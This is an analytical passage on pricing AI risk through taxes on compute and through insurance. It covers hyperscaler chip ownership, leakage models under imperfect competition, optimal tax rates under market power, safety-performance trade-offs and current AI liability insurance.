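The forecast for China is harder to accept as a share of computing because Europe 2031 measures power. China's chips are less efficient, so its share of the world's power is currently roughly twice its share of rated compute. If that ratio held, 15% of the world's power in 2031 would correspond to about 7% of the world's rated compute. A coalition of every country except China would then cover 85% of power and 93% of rated compute, measured in H100e, so a tax on electricity would leave about twice as large a share uncovered as a tax on rated compute.

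## Allowing for ownership by a few hyperscalers

Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The United States could tax those companies on all their chips and reach about as much compute as it hosts (72%). Taxing two more companies would raise the total to 78%. But concentrated ownership doesn't guarantee low leakage, because where only a few companies compete, one untaxed rival with spare capacity can replace half of the compute that a tax removes.

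### Who owns the chips

The five hyperscalers' share was 63% in the first quarter of 2024 and has risen since, according to Epoch AI. Google owns the most because it designs its own chips, TPUs, which account for almost four million of its five million H100e. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 with its world total of 20 million H100e.

| Owner | Million H100e | Share of world total |
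|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle (the rest of the 71%) | 6.9 | 34.5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| All others | 3.3 | 16.5% |

Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign to an owner, because neither company seems to have delivered any to outside buyers by the end of 2025. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign, so Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, then uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among them. It estimates that for most of 2025 Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, Meta for 13%, Amazon and Google for 9% each, and Oracle for 7–8%.

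Epoch AI checked Meta's share against the company's capital spending and raised it from 11%, because the lower figure implied that Nvidia's part of that spending had fallen during an AI building boom. Epoch AI also allows for the 5–10% discount that the largest buyers get. If they make up half the market and pay 10% less, each dollar they spend buys about 6% more chips than the average dollar.

The estimates leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which makes the hyperscalers' share slightly too low. Their division of AMD's chips rests mainly on one research firm's figures for 2024.

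The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, other customers led the growth in Nvidia's sales. Nvidia invests in smaller cloud companies, partly to stop a few buyers from dominating its market. Anthropic is also becoming an owner, having ordered $21 billion of TPUs directly from Broadcom, Google's supplier. Epoch AI expected about 600,000 of them to arrive in 2026. At 2.3 H100e each, they would make up about 3% of the world's stock at the end of the year.

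A US tax on owners would cover at least 78% of the world's compute, the combined share of the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. The upper limit is about 85%, which excludes Chinese companies' legal purchases (5.5%), smuggled chips (about 3%, the median estimate) and sovereign AI projects (about 6%), which mostly belong to companies outside the United States. The 6% figure assumes that sovereign projects took 15% of Nvidia's 2025 sales, that Nvidia supplied 60% of new compute, and that 2025 purchases were two-thirds of the stock.

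### Collecting from a few companies

Coordinated risk pricing means charging all large owners or developers the same price for the same risk. Governments could set the price as a tax, or companies and insurers could agree on it. A training run with $10 million of expected harm to others would then cost its developer an extra $10 million, whether Google or CoreWeave owned the chips. The higher rate for hyperscaler use in Senator Wyden's draft would not count as coordinated risk pricing.

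Research on carbon taxes shows how much a short list of taxpayers can help. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, calculate that the United States could cover 80% of its greenhouse gas emissions by collecting the tax at fewer than 3,000 points, such as refineries, before anyone burns the fuel. Covering close to 90% would cost modestly more, because the tax office would have to deal with sources other than fuel. Taxing seven companies would cover 78% of the world's AI compute. Taxing the rest would be much harder, since dozens of smaller cloud companies hold a good part of it and many of them are foreign.

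Having only a few owners makes a compute tax cheap to collect, but it doesn't help the tax target dangerous uses. A carbon tax is better targeted than a tax on chip owners because a tonne of coal releases nearly the same amount of carbon dioxide whoever burns it, and a refinery can claim a credit for oil that ends up in asphalt. The danger from a chip depends on what its user does with it.

Metcalf and Weisbach also recommend letting an expert agency revise the rate as evidence comes in, which would suit a risk tax whose first rate has to be a rough guess.

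The large owners publish audited accounts, but these don't list AI chips separately. Google's capital spending was about $90 billion in 2025, of which only $12–13 billion paid for TPU chips. Amazon's total includes warehouses. A tax office would therefore need each company's inventory of chips. It could compare that inventory with Nvidia's and Broadcom's sales records, so a company that left out many chips would risk being caught.

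A tax on the parent company also covers its chips in Malaysia or Finland without either country's help. Where a project has several owners, a test based on who controls the chips would be harder to avoid than one based on who owns the site. Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips at Stargate Abilene, for example, while two other companies own the site.

### How large owners can respond

A hyperscaler with sites in many countries can avoid a site tax without building anything. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 H100e busy in Virginia and 300 idle in Finland, and the United States taxes each hour of use at American sites. If the company moves 300 H100e of work to Finland, total computing worldwide stays the same, so leakage on that work is 100%.

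*Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) describes the same problem in electricity and calls it internal carbon leakage. If a Dutch carbon price cuts emissions from Dutch power stations by one tonne, but the Netherlands then imports electricity that emits a tonne to produce elsewhere in Europe, total emissions haven't fallen. A shared grid makes it easy to switch to imports, just as a company's own network makes it easy to move computing to another location.

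In 2026, data centers had little idle capacity to take on work moved from elsewhere. GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue grew 82% in a year while its backlog of orders nearly quadrupled. If spare capacity returns, a tax on everything the parent company owns would remove the gain from moving work between its own sites. Customers could still move to a company that the tax doesn't cover.

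Large taxpayers also have more reason to fight a tax. GSFM puts Google's planned capital spending for 2026 at $195–205 billion, so a 3% charge would come to about $6 billion. Google could justify spending heavily on lobbying to avoid that. If thousands of small firms shared the same bill, few would find it worth hiring a lobbyist.

Leading developers have asked for some regulation, but experts told the Associated Press that the companies seem to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). A developer might well support a risk charge that its rivals also had to pay, especially if it expected its own rate to be lower.

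The companies would have trouble setting the price themselves, because American competition law forbids competitors to agree on prices or to limit output together, whatever their motive. OpenAI told reporters in September 2026 that it had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development. A binding agreement to pause would limit output, so their lawyers would probably want the government's permission first. A tax avoids the problem because the government sets it. A 1945 law exempts much of the insurance business from federal competition law where states regulate it, but it's less clear whether that exemption would protect AI developers that set premiums for one another.

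The most serious difficulty is that the owners often aren't the ones creating the risk, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. SpaceX has also begun renting chips to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. If a cloud company adds a flat tax to its rental price, a careful developer and a reckless one pay the same extra amount per chip-hour, so the tax gives them a reason to use less compute but not to use it more safely.

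Charging by risk would require the cloud company to know what each tenant is doing, or the government to charge the tenant directly. Chips can also be rented out more than once. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again to its own customers. A tax on every rental payment would apply to those chips twice unless Microsoft could claim back the first charge.

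### Leakage with few competitors

The standard leakage formula assumes many sellers who treat the market price as given. Large cloud companies may instead consider that selling more compute lowers its price. In the simplest model of this behavior, the Cournot model, each company chooses how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given. We also assume that all compute is alike, that every company has spare capacity and the same constant cost per unit, and that demand is linear, so each extra unit sold lowers the price by the same amount.

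Suppose the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units sold, and each unit costs $40 to supply. Five companies then sell 10 units each at $50. If a government taxes four of them $6 per unit, their sales fall to 8 units each, the price rises to $54, and the untaxed company sells 14 units. Together, the taxed companies sell 8 fewer units than before and the untaxed company sells 4 more, so leakage is 50%.

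The result follows from how an untaxed company decides when to stop selling. One more unit earns it the price P minus the cost c, but lowers the price by b on all q units it sells. It therefore stops where:

P − c = bq

If the tax raises the price by p, each untaxed company sells p/b more, while customers buy p/b less in total. With u untaxed rivals, outside sales rise by up/b. The taxed companies must have cut that amount plus the p/b that customers gave up, so leakage is:

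L = up/b ÷ (u + 1)p/b = u / (u + 1)

Neither the number of taxed companies nor their market share affects the result. *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation* (Ritz, 2009) derives the same formula for polluting industries and extends it to products that are only partial substitutes. The last column assumes that an extra unit from an untaxed company lowers the taxed companies' price half as much as an extra unit of their own would.

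| Untaxed rivals with spare capacity | Leakage, identical products | Leakage, half-substitutable products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 40% |
| 10 | 91% | 45% |

In the five-company example, the tax covered 80% of sales and leakage was 50%. For that coverage, the competitive formula would put leakage at 17% if both elasticities were 1. Leakage is higher in the example because the untaxed company can expand easily. It sells 40% more when the price rises by 8%, so its supply elasticity is 5, and the competitive formula also gives 50% at that value. Leakage can therefore be high even when coverage is high, if the companies outside the tax have idle chips.

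Ritz finds that output leakage exceeds 50% under fairly weak conditions, such as two or more untaxed companies and a demand curve that isn't too strongly bowed. Stronger competition raises leakage. If identical companies compete on price alone, the untaxed ones take the whole market and leakage reaches 100%.

He applies the model to the European market for cold-rolled sheet steel, where 12 EU producers paid for carbon and three outside producers with 15% of the market did not. With linear demand, leakage would be 75% (3 ÷ 4) if the EU producers could cut emissions only by making less steel. Cleaner production lowers leakage, but it stays at about 25–30% or higher if EU producers cut their emissions per tonne by less than 20%. These results come from a model that ignores capacity limits, so they don't measure how much production actually moved.

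Cleaner production matters for the design of a risk tax because developers can lower the risk of each unit of compute as well as use fewer units. Suppose taxed developers use 100 units of compute, each with one unit of risk. If they cut 10 units and rivals add 5, leakage is 50%. If the tax also rewards safety measures and the developers lower the risk of each remaining unit by 10%, their total risk falls from 100 to 81. Rivals still add 5, so leakage is only 26% (5 ÷ 19). A flat charge per chip gives developers no reason to lower the risk of each unit.

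### When rivals have little room to grow

If the untaxed company in the five-company example can add only one unit instead of four, the taxed companies cut 5.6 units and leakage falls from 50% to 18%. If the untaxed company has no spare capacity, leakage is zero.

An American tax on owners would leave dozens of companies untaxed, including Chinese cloud companies and small providers in Europe and Asia. The formula would give a poor estimate of leakage for 2026, above 90%, if we put the number of these companies into it. This is because owners outside the seven large American companies hold only about 22% of the world's compute, some of those owners are American, and few are likely to have many idle chips.

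Untaxed companies could order more chips, however, and while chip output is fixed, they would get any chips the hyperscalers gave up. Their limited capacity keeps leakage low only until new chips arrive and they have space to install them. An estimator should use the capacity-limited result for the first year or two, then check how many chips untaxed companies have on order.

### When a tax equal to the harm is too high

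James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that Pigou's rule, a tax equal to the harm, can make things worse when the taxed company is a monopoly. A monopolist holds back output to keep its price up, so it already sells less than would be best for society if its product did no harm. A tax for the full harm cuts output further. In 1980 A. H. Barnett derived a formula for the best tax, which is lower the further the price is above the cost of making one more unit.

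The five-company example shows how large the correction can be. Suppose each unit does $15 of harm to others and the government taxes all five companies. The full cost of a unit, including that harm, is $55, so society would be best off with 45 units sold at that price. A $15 tax would lower sales to 37.5 units. A $6 tax would produce 45 units, because the companies add a $9 margin of their own. If the harm were less than $10 a unit, the best policy would be a subsidy.

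Market power doesn't always justify a lower tax. When two producers have different costs, the best tax can exceed the harm, because the tax moves production to the more efficient producer. *The Pigouvian Tax Rule in the Presence of an Eco-Industry* adds that the best rate also depends on the market power of the firms that sell pollution controls. For AI, those would be the sellers of safety testing and security.

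The hyperscalers don't seem to be holding back output, since a company that wanted to keep compute scarce would be unlikely to build as fast as they are. GSFM reports that Google raised its spending plan for 2026 by $15 billion, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

However, heavy spending doesn't prove competition, because a company can expand quickly and still build less than it would in a more competitive market. High margins are also inconclusive. In a shortage, prices rise above costs because nobody can get more chips, and a lower tax wouldn't add any. Buchanan's argument applies only to the part of the margin that comes from deliberately selling less.

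In 2026, that part is probably small among cloud companies, so the argument gives little reason to lower the rate. It could matter more once chips are plentiful. If a few companies then kept 20% margins by limiting supply, and the harm came to 10% of the price of compute, even a low tax would do more damage than good. If the expected harm were several times the price, the correction would hardly matter.

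### Compute prices and spending on safety

A tax that reduces compute could still raise total risk if developers saved money by neglecting safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a technology race in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

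Three numbers decide how a higher price of compute affects safety:

- α, the percentage by which safety improves when a developer spends 1% more compute on it
- β, the percentage by which performance improves when a developer spends 1% more compute on it
- θ, the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%

When the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, meaning that extra performance creates danger faster than extra safety work can remove it. If θ is smaller than α/β, a higher price makes disaster more likely.

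Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is at θ = 1. Suppose also that a developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a price rise makes it halve its compute for both safety and performance. If θ is 2, the chance falls to about 7%. If θ is 0.5, it rises to nearly 12%, because the lost safety work matters more than the lost performance. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely, which would favour a tax.

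They also find that a large enough discount for one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller discount can make disaster more likely. The benefit of a large discount depends on the prize for winning being fixed. If a developer also gained from reaching a more powerful model sooner, it would keep pushing for performance even without rivals.

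A coalition that taxes only its own developers gives the others a relative discount. In Jensen and colleagues' model, when the trade-off is strong, helping the weaker of two developers catch up encourages both to cut corners. An American tax that left a weaker foreign rival untaxed might have a similar effect, though the model tests subsidies, not this kind of tax. Charging all developers the same price would avoid this effect.

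The model is too simple to use for setting a tax rate. Jensen and colleagues solve it numerically for selected values and don't prove that its results hold in general. The model also covers only one round of competition, with no developers entering or leaving, so it can't show whether a tax would drive a developer out of business or lead a new one to start up abroad.

### Attempts to insure AI risk

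Nothing companies or governments have announced so far amounts to coordinated risk pricing. Insurance comes closest, because a premium puts a price on risk and an insurer can charge less for safer behaviour, but the cover on offer is tiny compared with the risks. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (October 2026) reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Specialist insurers think the largest AI companies may face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, and a $50 million policy would pay 0.5% of a $10 billion claim.

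Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that OpenAI had arranged cover of perhaps $300 million for new AI risks by October 2025, although reports disagreed on the amount. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns to insure itself, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, citing the Financial Times. A captive sets money aside for claims but doesn't provide an outsider's judgement of the risk.

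Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

Insurers have coordinated more on excluding AI than on pricing it. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, published forms in January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026. Their main worry is that thousands of businesses rely on the same few models. A broker at Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands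 of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in a shared model.

Some insurance products do cover AI explicitly. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that insurers cover some of the losses, exclude others and leave the rest unclear under older policies. Insurance this uneven can't make every developer pay the same price for the same risk.

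It is also uncertain whether the largest developers would buy insurance priced to reflect their risk. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told Hindustan Times that these developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but can't find it. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they are bad customers for insurers, because they can mostly pay their own losses and know far more about their models than any insurer does. Both could be right if developers want cover for the largest claims and would rather pay the smaller ones themselves.

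Several proposals would bring developers into one scheme. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests a mutual (an insurer that the frontier developers would own together), along with catastrophe bonds and government support. Investors in a catastrophe bond earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could also push developers towards tougher safety standards.

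LawAI, a legal research organisation, explains why a shared insurer might price risk better than separate ones. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, so an insurer that covers most of the street saves on claims from the neighbours as well as from that house. Suppose a safety measure costs one AI developer $8 million and saves it $5 million in expected claims, while saving other developers $6 million. The developer wouldn't pay for it alone, but an insurer covering all of them would gain $3 million by paying for it. The insurer still wouldn't price in harm that never leads to a successful claim, which could include most of the damage from a catastrophe.

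CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls on Congress to prepare a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Under the current law, reactor owners buy private insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident costs more than the policy pays, so each has a financial interest in how safely the others operate. An AI version would leave out Chinese developers, as would an American tax on developers.
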